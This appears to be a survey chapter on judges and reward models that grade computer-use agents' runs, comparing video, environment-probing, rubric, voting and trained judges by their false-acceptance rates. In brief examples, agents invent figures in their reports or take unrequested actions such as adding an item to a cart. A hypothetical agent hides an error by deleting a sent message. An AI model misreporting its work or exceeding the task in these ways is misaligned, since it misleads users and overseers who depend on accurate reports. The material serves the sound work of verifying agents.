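*Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ExeVRM, a judge that receives no log, only the instruction and a video made of one screenshot after each step. The judge can't be misled by anything the agent wrote in its log, and it works with any agent whose screen someone can record.

The team fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 53,000 runs. Roughly 23,000 came from 30 agents attempting OSWorld tasks, and scripted checks labeled them. The other 30,000 came from two collections of mostly successful demonstrations. To create failures from these, the team had GPT-5.2 write plausible instructions that did not match what happened on the screen.

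Long videos contain far more image data than a model can easily process, so ExeVRM discards parts that add little. It divides each screenshot into small patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and applies two tests:

1. It joins neighbouring patches that look alike and drops any joined area of more than 40 patches. This removes large blank backgrounds.
2. It compares each patch with the last distinct version at the same position. It drops the new patch if their cosine similarity, a measure on which 1 means the same direction, is above 0.9999. This removes parts of the screen that have not changed.

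A patch stays only if it passes both tests. The method let the team train on images 720 pixels high instead of 360, which raised the larger model's accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7%. The smaller model gained only 0.8 points.

The test set has 789 items, half of them successes, in four groups. Every judge saw up to 100 frames and no log.

| Judge | Accuracy, all items | Recall, all items | Accuracy, agents on Ubuntu |
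|---|---|---|---|
| ExeVRM 8B | 84.7% | 87.7% | 82.5% |
| Seed-2.0 Pro | 80.3% | 74.7% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1% | 76.7% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% | 56.7% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 67.7% | 49.9% | 71.4% |

ExeVRM leads overall because it accepted more of the successes. By calculation, it also accepted more of the failures, about 18% compared with 14% for Seed-2.0 Pro, a ByteDance model. On Android, ExeVRM accepted about 28% of the failures.

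ExeVRM's lead also disappears on the Ubuntu runs by real agents, although the differences are within the margin of error. Failures in the other three groups come mostly from mismatched instructions. ExeVRM trained on thousands of similar examples, so it may have learned to recognise both failures on the screen and features of the instructions that GPT-5.2 wrote.

Song and colleagues conclude that video is better than a few screenshots, after comparing ExeVRM, their fine-tuned video judge, with four earlier judging methods. One of these methods, a judge given the first and last screenshots and a detailed action history, scored 58.5% on human recordings from Ubuntu and 78.2% on those from Mac and Windows when run with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. ExeVRM scored 84.0% and 89.0%. But the earlier methods used the model without fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of video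 from the effect of training.

Without fine-tuning, the same model scored 69.0% and 66.5% from video, better than the two-screenshot judge on Ubuntu but worse on Mac and Windows. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the published rates imply that about 75% of the Mac and Windows runs used to score the earlier methods were successes, compared with 50% of those used for the video scores.

The stronger evidence for video is that general-purpose models judged about 85% of the real agents' runs correctly without any log. A judge that sees the whole run can apparently recover much of the information in the log. However, these runs cover only ten tasks, and Song and colleagues did not give the same judges the log for comparison. Most OSWorld tasks end in a changed file or setting, and video would be less useful for a task that ends with a written answer, because the answer may never appear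 on screen.

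## Judges that inspect the environment after the run

A recording shows only what reached the screen or the agent's log. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to export a slide deck to the desktop as res.png. The final screenshot may look the same whether the program saved the file to the desktop, saved it to another folder or saved nothing. A recording also may not show whether a setting will survive a restart or whether a database row has changed.

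The screen can also make a finished task look unfinished. In one spreadsheet run, the agent filled a column from the command line, but the open spreadsheet didn't refresh. GPT-5.5 scored the run 0 from the screenshots. When the same model could read the file, it found the right values in all 29 rows.

Several research groups have given a general-purpose judge access to the environment after the agent stops, instead of writing a scripted check for each task.

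### Three kinds of access

In the simplest arrangement, a program collects a dump of the environment's state and gives it to the judge. Voyager's critic worked this way. The judge in *CUA-Universe* receives command-line output, evidence from exported files, and up to 15 screenshots. For tasks that produce a file, it is prompted to treat the command-line output and the file as authoritative. This judge accepted only about 1% of failed runs. Most of the runs it rejected were not obvious failures, since annotators checked 480 of them and called 406 partial successes. The weakness of a dump is that the judge can't inspect anything the program left out.

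With query tools, the judge chooses which files, settings or database tables to read. In a live environment, it can also open menus, switch tabs or restart a program. These actions can reveal a setting whose file the judge can't find, but they may also change what it is judging.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early judge with query tools. The judge graded finished coding projects against 365 requirements across 55 tasks. For each requirement, it mapped the project's structure, located the relevant files, read them and gave a verdict. Three experts labelled the same requirements and debated their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

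On projects by the coding agent OpenHands, this judge matched the experts on 90.4% of requirements, compared with 60.4% for a plain language-model judge. The published figures imply that the plain judge rejected 83% of the requirements the agent had met, while the judge with tools rejected 11%. Both accepted only 7% or 8% of the unmet requirements. When the plain judge also received a record of the agent's work, its agreement with the experts rose to 70.8%, but it then accepted about 26% of the unmet requirements. The judge with tools accepted 9% when given the same record.

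Adding components to the judge did not always help. Zhuge and colleagues gave it a memory of its earlier verdicts, but removed the memory because one mistake led to others.

### Checking conditions one at a time

The Interactive Reward Agent extends this approach to desktop programs. Its procedure has four steps:

1. A model reads the instruction and the first and last screenshots, then lists the conditions that must hold if the task is complete.
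2. For each condition, it picks a tool, reads the result and decides whether it needs more evidence.
3. It marks a condition as met only if it has found explicit evidence. Unclear conditions count as unmet.
4. The score is the share of conditions met, and a score above 0.8 counts as success.

System tools run commands and read files or the accessibility tree. Application tools extract the contents of documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Interface tools click, type and scroll, and the prompt instructs the judge to use them only as a last resort.

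A run that misses one of N conditions scores 1 − 1/N, which exceeds the 0.8 threshold only when N is at least six. A run with six or more conditions can therefore miss one and still pass, however important that condition is, while a run with fewer must meet them all.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on GUI-RewardBench, a set of 321 Ubuntu runs by two agents. Judging 192 of these requires inspecting an output file, and judging another 89 requires checking hidden settings. Only 40 can usually be judged from the screen, so the benchmark strongly favours judges that can inspect files and settings. The error rates below come from the published counts.

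| Judge | Access | Accuracy | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI | Recording | 67.6% | 19% | 44% |
| DigiRL | Recording | 78.5% | 5% | 36% |
| DistRL | Recording | 78.8% | 6% | 35% |
| Interactive Reward Agent, Qwen3.6 | Live environment | 85.0% | 10% | 20% |
| Interactive Reward Agent, GPT-5.4 | Live environment | 85.4% | 5% | 24% |
| Interactive Reward Agent, GPT-5.5 | Live environment | 86.9% | 5% | 22% |

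WebRL, a fourth judge without access to the environment, accepted only one run. The interactive judge with GPT-5.5 outperformed DigiRL and DistRL almost entirely because it recognised more of the successful runs. All three accepted similarly few failed runs.

The screenshot judges are strict partly because of the threshold. In two of the published examples, the screenshot judge gave a successful run 0.75, which counted as a rejection. One of these tasks required VLC, a media player, to keep a minimal interface after a restart. The screenshot showed the right interface but couldn't show whether VLC had saved the setting, so a middling score was reasonable.

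Comparing results on the same model better isolates the method's effect. GPT-5.5 reached 78.5% with only the first and last screenshots, and the full method added 8.4 points. It added 9.1 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.2 for Qwen3.6. These baselines didn't include the agent's log, which had raised accuracy substantially in OSReward, so the method's advantage over a judge with the full record could be smaller.

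Letting a judge operate the interface doesn't always help. When Shi and colleagues gave judges only interface tools, both GPT models improved, but Qwen3.6 rejected many more successful runs. They suggest that a judge that operates the interface unreliably fails to find the evidence and wrongly concludes that the agent failed. Even with every tool available, Qwen3.6 used half of its tool calls to operate the interface, while GPT-5.5 used 6% of its calls this way and mostly ran commands.

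In a separate test on 100 runs of newly generated tasks, the GPT-5.5 version agreed with human labels on 94. It accepted none of the 71 failures and rejected 6 of the 29 successes. Five of those six runs involved office documents. Because the test included only 71 failures, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 5%.

### A correct picture in an unsaved file

A user asked an agent to mirror a figure horizontally in GIMP, an image editor. The agent flipped the image in the program, but the run ended with the save dialog still open, so the file on disk did not contain the change.

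A judge could determine whether the image was flipped horizontally by comparing the saved file with the original. If the image is W pixels wide, column x of the saved file should match column W − 1 − x of the original, apart from any compression changes. Here, column x would still match column x of the original.

The interactive judge could have run this comparison, but it never listed saving as a condition. It tried to dismiss the dialog, then found an "Undo Flip Layer" entry in the accessibility tree and took this as proof of the flip. It gave the run full marks because the user hadn't asked for a saved file. Shi and colleagues count this as a false acceptance, since people who edit an image usually expect to keep the result. The instruction is somewhat ambiguous, but the example shows that a judge with full access can still check the wrong thing.

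Some of the other published errors are also disagreements about what counts as success. When a user wanted Chrome to warn about unsafe websites, the judge accepted the browser's standard protection, but the benchmark required the enhanced level. When another user wanted the terminal to use the Solarized Dark theme, the judge rejected a different dark theme that the benchmark allowed. The judge's reading here is arguably closer to what the user asked.

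### Probing phones and desktops

On phones, too, the final screen may not show whether the task succeeded. An agent may take two photos and stop in the camera app, where nothing on the screen confirms how many it took. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by splitting the judge's work between two models. A general-purpose reasoning model writes a small follow-up task, such as finding the newest photos in the gallery. A second model, trained to operate phones, carries it out and then summarises both the original run and the follow-up as short claims. The reasoning model compares the claims and decides whether the original task succeeded.

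ProRe's average accuracy across three agents was 93.7%, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that used only recordings. The paper also reports an F1 gain of 19.4 points, but about 15.6 of those points come from one agent, for which F1 rose from 20.0 to 66.7. That agent succeeded on only 7.9% of its tasks, or about nine runs. Accuracy gains on two other phone benchmarks were smaller, at 1.5 and 3.0 points.

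Dai and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time. The rates here come from the shares they published for each outcome.

| Version | Accuracy | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probing | 88.8% | 16% | 6% |
| Probing with a generic question | 89.5% | 6% | 15% |
| Probing with a planned task | 91.4% | 4% | 13% |
| Planned task and comparison of claims | 93.1% | 7% | 6% |

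Simple probing made the judge stricter but hardly more accurate. Comparing claims led the judge to accept most of the successful runs it had been rejecting, along with a few more failed runs.

Accuracy depends heavily on the skill of the probing model. The version above used V-Droid, a phone agent that completed about two-thirds of its probing tasks on this benchmark. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as the probe, accuracy was 85.7%, below the 88.8% the same system reached without probing. Two of the other four probing models also gave accuracy below 88.8%.

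*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that ProRe probes too often and makes too little use of the recording. Its own judge, VAGEN, starts with evidence that takes little effort to gather and stops when it has enough. It first reads the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, from which another model has removed the agent's plans. If these aren't enough, it opens earlier screenshots. It runs commands or operates the software only if it still can't decide.

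Every judge in the desktop test used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and people labelled the runs. The first two judges in the table saw only recordings. The false-positive rates are estimates from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Judge | Sonnet 4.5's runs: failures accepted | Successes rejected | Accuracy | UI-TARS's runs: failures accepted | Successes rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
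| ZeroGUI | 25% | 12% | 83.7% | 10% | 21% | 86.7% |
| FullTrajEval | 24% | 11% | 84.7% | 11% | 23% | 85.3% |
| ProRe | 19% | 9% | 87.3% | 9% | 18% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN | 12% | 5% | 92.9% | 5% | 10% | 93.4% |

VAGEN roughly halved both kinds of error. This is stronger evidence that inspecting the environment reduces false acceptances than the GUI-RewardBench result, where the best recording-based judges already made few. On phone runs by Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN's lead was smaller. It scored 93.1%, compared with 91.4% for ProRe and 87.9% for FullTrajEval. With 116 tasks, those gaps are two and six runs.

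When Cui and colleagues removed the judge's ability to operate the interface, accuracy on the desktop runs fell by about four points. Removing commands and Python code lowered it by one point or less. This is compatible with GPT-5.5 having worked mostly through commands in the Interactive Reward Agent. A judge can often read a setting from either a file or a menu, so losing one route has little effect on accuracy if the other still works.

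Cui and colleagues also argue that checking a task is easier than doing it, because Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of the desktop tasks, but its judgments of its own attempts matched the benchmark's scripts 83.1% of the time. These percentages aren't comparable, because a judge that accepted every attempt would have been right 55.9% of the time. The number of steps is better evidence, since judging took 17.4 steps on average and acting took 28.5.

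### When the evidence doesn't help

Reading the environment helps less when the hard part is interpreting it. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from GUI-RewardBench, tested judges with and without tools on 516 runs of tasks covering web research, file systems and databases, and office programs. On average, tools raised the F1 score of both main judges by about 13 points.

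GPT-5 mini gained the most on presentations, from 45.1 to 76.3, and the least on databases, from 65.5 to 67.3. The next table combines the published error rates within each area. "Deep search" means research questions that take several steps to answer.

| Runs | Judge | Failures accepted, without → with tools | Successes rejected, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office programs (104) | GPT-5 mini | 28% → 16% | 53% → 27% |
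| Office programs (104) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% → 18% | 38% → 20% |
| Files and databases (229) | GPT-5 mini | 44% → 37% | 31% → 27% |
| Files and databases (229) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58% → 52% | 22% → 8% |
| Deep search (156) | GPT-5 mini | 39% → 37% | 38% → 28% |
| Deep search (156) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 21% → 36% | 49% → 17% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted about half of the failed runs on file and database tasks, even though it could inspect every file and table. On deep search tasks, it accepted more failed runs with tools than without them. Its F1 still rose from 62.9 to 82.1 because it also recognised many more successes, so the F1 score hides the increase in false acceptances.

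Tools lowered F1 in a few cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on file-system tasks. GPT-5 mini's score on searches that collect many items fell from 60.8 to 51.1 with a different tool-calling framework, although it had improved with the original one.

*AJ-Bench* sorts DeepSeek-V3.2's errors by cause. In every area, more than three-quarters came from misreading a tool's output or drawing the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. Far fewer came from failing to call a tool or calling the wrong one.

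In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge found all seven pairs and recognised that a strict reading required moving both copies, but it accepted the run because it considered the agent's interpretation "defensible". In another run, the agent had to fix a bug in a program. The judge read the whole file and traced the agent's edit, but never examined the faulty line.

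More reasoning did not reliably raise F1. GPT-5 mini averaged 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 77 with or without its reasoning mode. Allowing more rounds of interaction raised F1, mostly in the first few rounds. These judges were modest models by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may use the same evidence better.

### Restoring the environment

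All of these methods need more than a stored recording. Someone must keep the machine as the agent left it, save a snapshot, or rebuild the final state by repeating the agent's actions. For GUI-RewardBench, Shi and colleagues replayed 327 runs three times each and dropped six whose final state was unstable. *AJ-Bench* leaves out desktop tasks with unpredictable pop-ups, as well as research tasks about prices or travel, where the web pages change too quickly.

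Live websites are the hardest environments to inspect after a run. Repeating a purchase would buy the product again, and the judge would need the user's account to look up the order. The published accuracies therefore come from tasks whose final state researchers could restore, and they are weak evidence of how accurately a judge would assess a booking or payment on a real site.

### Judges that disturb what they inspect

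A judge that operates software makes the same kinds of mistakes as the agents it grades. GPT-5.5 tried to close and reopen VLC to test whether the program would keep its minimal interface, but it missed the close button three times and then read the configuration file instead. In another run, it repeatedly misclicked while trying to open a picture of a receipt. Both verdicts were right, but a stray click could have closed a document or changed a setting.

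Such changes also make accuracy harder to measure. Shi and colleagues ran each task's scripted check after the judge had finished and used the result as the label. 171 of the runs passed this check when screenshot judges graded them, but only 152 passed when the GPT-5.5 version graded them. Some of the difference could come from replays that turned out differently. The judge may also have spoiled finished tasks, and if it then reported failure, its verdict counted as correct.

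In the worst case of this kind, the judge spoiled 19 successful runs and then rejected them. Its accuracy on the agents' original work would then be 260 of 321, or 81%, and it would have rejected 31% of the successes. That is still slightly better than the screenshot judges, but most of its advantage would be gone.

Giving the judge read-only access avoids much of this risk. Cui and colleagues did this to get several verdicts from one environment without resetting it. The judge can still look through files and settings, but it can't run tests that require changing the environment, such as by restarting a program.

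### What the final state leaves out

The state of the environment after a run doesn't show everything that happened during it. If an agent sends a message to the wrong person and then deletes it from the sent folder, the mailbox may look untouched. A task can also require an action that leaves no file behind, such as playing a video for a minute.

A judge can also miss side effects that persist. Under the Interactive Reward Agent's prompt, the judge must consider only the final state and must not add conditions beyond the instruction. A judge that follows these rules closely will confirm that the right file exists but has no reason to check whether the agent deleted others.

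The recording remains useful in these cases. When Cui and colleagues stopped VAGEN from opening earlier screenshots, its accuracy fell by almost three points, even though it could still inspect the live environment.

### The cost of a verdict

On GUI-RewardBench, GPT-5.5 used about 3,000 tokens per screenshot verdict. Its median interactive verdict used about 15,000, but the mean was nearly 60,000 because a few difficult runs led to long investigations. Qwen3.6 averaged about 139,000 tokens per interactive verdict, 47 times as many as it used per screenshot verdict.

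VAGEN keeps its cost down by starting with the recording. It viewed about 12 screenshots for each run by Sonnet 4.5, half as many as ProRe and slightly fewer than ZeroGUI, which never touches the environment. Dai and colleagues estimate that a ProRe verdict costs about six cents. Their breakdown covers planning the probe and comparing the claims, so it appears to leave out the cost of keeping the phone or virtual machine available until the judge has finished.

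## Methods for reducing false acceptances

A judge that inspects the environment needs access to the machine in the state the agent left it. Researchers have also tried to reduce false acceptances using only the recording, by changing the judge's procedure, combining verdicts or training a judge for the task. Any judge will accept fewer failures if it rejects more runs, so balanced accuracy is a better test of these methods than the false-positive rate alone.

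### Setting the standard before seeing the run

Self-grounded verification, a method from Andrade and colleagues, has a model judge an agent's run in two steps. The model first receives the instruction and the opening screenshot, and describes what an agent should do to complete the task. It then receives the instruction, its description and the whole run, and gives its verdict. An ordinary judge gives its verdict from the instruction and the run alone.

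In one task, an agent must add the cheapest opaque phone case to a shopping cart. Before seeing the run, a model can work out that the agent should compare prices and confirm that the case is opaque. If the model sees the run first, it may instead find reasons to approve whatever the agent did.

On VisualWebArena, asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason with the run in view before giving its verdict raised the share of failed runs it rejected only from 44% to 47%. Self-grounded verification raised it to 71%. The next table gives results for three judges across the web and desktop runs, measured against scripted checks.

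| Judge | Failures accepted, before → after | Successes rejected, before → after | Balanced accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% → 35% | 4% → 8% | 68% → 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% → 24% | 6% → 12% | 75% → 82% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 22% → 13% | 14% → 15% | 82% → 86% |

GPT-4.1 Mini improved the most, catching 25 percentage points more of the failures. The other 13 combinations of model and reasoning setting gained between 8 and 21 points. Recall fell in 13 of the 14 cases, by up to 6 points, although Andrade and colleagues write that the method improves all metrics. The judges became stricter, but they also got better at telling successes from failures, since balanced accuracy rose in all 14 cases.

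Some of the lost recall comes from lenient scripted checks, such as the one described earlier that passed a purchase without any price comparison. A judge that rejects such a run for lack of evidence is scored as wrong, although many people would agree with the rejection.

The method also did better than the human-written criteria for VisualWebArena described earlier. With those criteria, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected only 53% of failures at about the same recall. This may be because the model writes a new description for each task, whereas people wrote the criteria for the benchmark.

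A model other than the judge can write the description. Andrade and colleagues found that weaker models could write useful descriptions for stronger ones, including models from other families, and that several varied descriptions helped more than one. Moderate errors in a description did little harm.

The remaining errors still matter when few runs succeed. At the average success rate in these runs, about 34.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's precision would rise from 52% to 66%, so about a third of the runs it accepted would still be failures.

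### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues also set the standard first in the Universal Verifier, their judge for web tasks. In early versions, one request both wrote the rubric and scored it, and the model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. The final version separates the two jobs:

1. A model writes the rubric from the instruction alone and checks whether any criteria depend on one another.
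2. It rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones for each.
3. It extracts evidence from those screenshots, decides which conditional criteria apply, and corrects any assumptions in the rubric that turned out to be false.
4. It scores the rubric from the agent's text alone and again with the screenshots. If the agent's claims conflict with the screenshots, the screenshots prevail.
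5. It looks for side effects that the rubric did not anticipate.
6. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and then diagnoses any failures.

The rubric has to stay close to the request. In one task, the user asked for a live music event on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed, but under a rubric without these additions it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

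Scoring a run twice, with and without screenshots, helps expose invented facts. A judge that sees the screenshots may supply evidence for a claim the agent never established, so a difference between the two scores flags the claim for closer checking. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved by 6.2% on a standard measure, but the paper on its screen gave 2.8%.

Checking for side effects in a separate pass can catch unwanted actions that a rubric misses, since no rubric can list them all in advance. In one case, this pass caught an agent that was supposed to compare shipping options for a car part but also added the part to the cart.

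Together, these steps took 65 requests for a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, although most of the requests can run in parallel. The last steps can also be repeated several times, with the outcome decided by majority vote.

#### Results on two test sets

The table shows the Universal Verifier's results with GPT-5.2, averaged over three runs of the judge.

| Test set | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Balanced accuracy (calculated) |
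|---|---|---|---|
| 140 runs, labelled in-house | 0.01 | 0.32 | 84% |
| 106 runs, labelled through Browserbase | 0.08 | 0.31 | 81% |

A human expert revised the judge in 32 rounds over three weeks, comparing each version with the labels on the 140 runs. The 106 runs are therefore the stronger test, although their labels come from annotators who had already seen the judge's verdicts. The judge missed 62% of the successes under the same annotators' initial labels.

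The 106 runs include only 17 successes, so even under the revised labels the 95% confidence interval for the false-negative rate is wide, roughly 13% to 53%. Having so few successes also keeps precision to about 62% despite the low false-positive rate. On average, the judge accepted about 12 successes and 7 failures.

Rosset and colleagues also had an AI coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, revise the verifier to raise kappa on the 140 runs without raising the false-positive rate. The agent did worse than the expert when it started without the expert's prompts, but it improved on those prompts when it started from the best version of them.

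Its most useful change gave the rubric score to the model that decides the outcome. If the score was at least 95%, the model had to name a specific critical problem before it could fail the run. This targeted false rejections, the verifier's main weakness. However, kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 even when the agent's prompts stayed the same, so small gains on this set could be due to chance.

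### Design compared with model choice

Tests by Rosset and colleagues on the 140 runs only partly support their claim that design matters more than the model. The Universal Verifier figures here come from a separate experiment, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Design | Model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Balanced accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 66% |
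| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 76% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 73% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0% | 28% | 86% |

Switching from the old design to the Universal Verifier raised balanced accuracy by 10 to 13 points, and switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 raised it by 8 to 10. Changing the model reduced false acceptances much more, lowering the false-positive rate by about 35 points with either design, while changing the design lowered it by about 10. The new design helped mainly by accepting successful runs that the old one had rejected.

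On the 106 runs, the Universal Verifier's design had less effect on balanced accuracy. With GPT-5.2, the WebVoyager judge reached 77% and the Universal Verifier reached 81%. The Universal Verifier reduced false acceptances from 28% to 8% but raised false rejections from 18% to 31%.

A good rubric can't fully make up for a weak model. When GPT-4o used rubrics written by GPT-5.2, it accepted 34% of the failures, compared with 36% when it used its own. OpenAI's o4-mini benefited more, and its false-positive rate fell from 15% to 7%.

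These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that none of five published methods was significantly more accurate than their simple judge on phone runs. But neither study compared the Universal Verifier with the simple judge. There may also have been more room to improve accuracy on the web runs, because invented facts and side effects count against a run in the labels, and the Universal Verifier explicitly checks for both.

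The older web judges kept their original prompts in the comparison. Giving a simple judge the same written rules would show how much of the improvement comes from the rules and how much from the extra steps.

An elaborate method can also reduce false acceptances just by being stricter, as the phone method that checks each sub-goal in turn did with GPT-5-mini. Its balanced accuracy was 79%, compared with 91% for the simple judge, and it used more than five times as many tokens.

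These results favour starting with a capable model and a simple prompt, then adding steps that address known errors, since having more steps is not an advantage in itself. On long web tasks, gathering separate evidence for each criterion and checking for invented facts both have a clear purpose.

### Voting

Voting is most effective when judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right on 90% of runs and err independently, the probability that at least two are right is

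0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

In OSReward, Sun and colleagues found that a vote among the three best judges was roughly 91% accurate, only about one percentage point better than the best judge alone. The judges often failed on the same runs. Using models from different companies helped little, since agreement between judges (kappa) was 0.73 within a model family and 0.71 across families.

Sun and colleagues also report that at least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of runs. This figure is weak evidence of how accurate a combined judge could be, because a combined judge would have to work out which verdict to trust. A pair of judges, one that accepts every run and one that rejects every run, would score 100% on the same measure.

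Repeated votes by a single judge helped little in the VisualWebArena test described earlier, and they did no better with reasoning turned on. Gemini 2.5 Flash still rejected 55% of failures on VisualWebArena, and its rejection rate for failures on OSWorld fell from 73% to 71%.

#### Choosing the number of votes

Voting can let the user choose whether to reduce false acceptances or false rejections. Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods, all using GPT-5-mini, and varied the number of votes needed to accept a run. The table includes the simple judge, one of the six, for comparison.

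| Rule | Precision | Recall | Failures accepted (calculated) | Accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge alone | 88.3% | 95.1% | 14% | 91% |
| At least 3 of 6 votes | 90.0% | 93.3% | 12% | 91% |
| At least 4 of 6 votes | 92.6% | 84.1% | 8% | 88% |
| At least 5 of 6 votes | 95.1% | 67.4% | 4% | 81% |

Requiring five votes instead of three removes about two-thirds of the false acceptances but raises the share of successes rejected from 7% to 33%. Neither rule is more accurate than the simple judge. The six methods together use about 59,000 tokens per run, compared with 3,500 for the simple judge.

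For an agent that succeeds only one time in ten, the same error rates would give a precision of about 47% with three votes and 66% with five.

Voting also can't make up for a lenient model. When the six methods used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, requiring five votes gave 87.1% precision and 87.8% recall, and about 15% of failures still passed. The simple judge on GPT-5-mini passed roughly as many failures and rejected fewer successes.

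### Longer reasoning and graded answers

In OSReward, more reasoning helped weaker judges more than strong ones. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 2.8 points, but a higher reasoning setting raised Claude Opus 4.6's by only 0.4 points, to 90.0%. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest setting. These gains brought Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to about the 90% working standard for training, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether false acceptances fell.

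The order of the steps seems to matter more than the amount of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 64% of failures with only its reasoning mode, 76% with only self-grounded verification, and 78% with both.

Giving one judge "partial success" as an additional answer option made it less lenient on VisualWebArena. With any graded scale, however, someone still has to decide which answers count as success.

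Wang and colleagues tried changing this cutoff in the phone method that counts sub-goals. With GPT-5-mini, accepting runs that met at least 80% of the sub-goals, instead of all of them, raised recall from 63.8% to 77.4% and lowered precision from 92.3% to 85.6%. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 81.2% but remained far below the simple judge's.

Asking the judge to rate its confidence was even less useful. With every model, the simple judge reported high confidence in at least 95% of its verdicts and never reported low confidence, so a user can't use the ratings to filter out doubtful acceptances.

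### Training a judge on selected verdicts

Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd, a pair of open-weight judges, to be less lenient while remaining cheap enough to use in large training runs. Both are built on Qwen3.5 models, one with 9 billion parameters and the other with 35 billion, of which it uses only about 3 billion at a time.

#### Selecting the data

Sun and colleagues had several strong models judge each run with different numbers of screenshots, which produced about 322,000 verdicts. They kept a run only if the judges were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest ones dissented, and about 85% of the runs passed. The final data contain nearly 100,000 samples, each with a verdict and a written explanation.

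Agreement among judges is more useful for filtering training data than in a vote, because researchers can discard disputed runs, whereas a judge in use has to give a verdict on every run. The filter can't remove errors that all the judges share, so if every judge accepts the same false claim, the run enters the training data as a success. The filter also removes many ambiguous runs, which a judge most needs to learn from.

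The evidence that the labels are correct is indirect. Sun and colleagues inspected false successes that the model had trouble learning and attributed the trouble to the difficulty of the runs, not to wrong labels. They also tested the finished judges on OSReward's human labels, which were not used in training.

#### Training in two stages

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on about 96,600 samples, in which the model learns to reproduce the selected verdicts and explanations. Most of the explanations came from one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, because mixing styles had made early training unstable.

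The second stage used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs. Most were false successes that the model misjudged in its default answer but sometimes judged correctly when it answered several times. For each run, the model produced eight answers, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the eight. A correct verdict in the required format earned 1 point, a wrong verdict in that format earned 0.1, and any other answer earned 0.

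Fine-tuning produced most of the gain in accuracy. Reinforcement learning mainly shifted the balance of errors, so the model accepted fewer failed attempts but rejected more successful ones.

#### Accuracy and cost

The table compares both versions with their starting models and two commercial judges. Each cell gives the result on all of OSReward, then on its hard subset.

| Judge | Failures accepted, all / hard | Successes rejected, all / hard | Balanced accuracy, all / hard |
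|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, before training | 40% / 86% | 1% / 2% | 79% / 56% |
| OS-Shepherd 9B | 14% / 42% | 13% / 34% | 86% / 62% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, before training | 26% / 63% | 8% / 16% | 84% / 60% |
| OS-Shepherd 35B | 14% / 40% | 15% / 31% | 86% / 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% / 56% | 3% / 14% | 88% / 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% / 30% | 9% / 30% | 90% / 70% |

Training cut the 9B model's false-positive rate by nearly two-thirds on the full set. It also made the model reject many more successes, but balanced accuracy rose by about seven points. The larger version was hardly better, which suggests that the data and training method mattered more than size.

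At May 2026 prices, grading all 1,019 runs would cost about $1.36 with OS-Shepherd 9B, about $2 with Gemini 3 Flash, about $45 with GPT-5.5 and at least $86 with Opus 4.8. For a modest training run that needs 51,200 verdicts, Sun and colleagues estimate $68 with OS-Shepherd 9B and about $4,000 with Opus 4.8.

Sun and colleagues report that the 9B version of OS-Shepherd has higher plain accuracy on the hard subset than any judge at a similar price. It scored 60.2%, compared with 57.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. But plain accuracy favours strict judges on this subset because 70% of the runs are failures, and Gemini 3 Flash has the higher balanced accuracy on both sets. OS-Shepherd is the better choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid false acceptances or needs a judge they can run themselves.

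#### Performance on other benchmarks

The reduced leniency carried over to runs from OSWorld and AndroidWorld, where both versions of OS-Shepherd agreed with the scripted checks more often than the other open judges in the comparison. Sun and colleagues found that the 9B version caught more failures but recognised somewhat fewer successes, so its balanced accuracy changed little. They did not test specialised open judges such as Web-Shepherd and GUI-Shepherd, which need different inputs, so OS-Shepherd's lead is only over general-purpose models.

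Other trained judges may transfer less well. WebJudge-7B was trained on web runs, which may explain its low accuracy on the phone runs from Wang and colleagues. The published figures imply that it accepted about 42% of the failed phone runs, three times the rate of the simple judge with GPT-5-mini.

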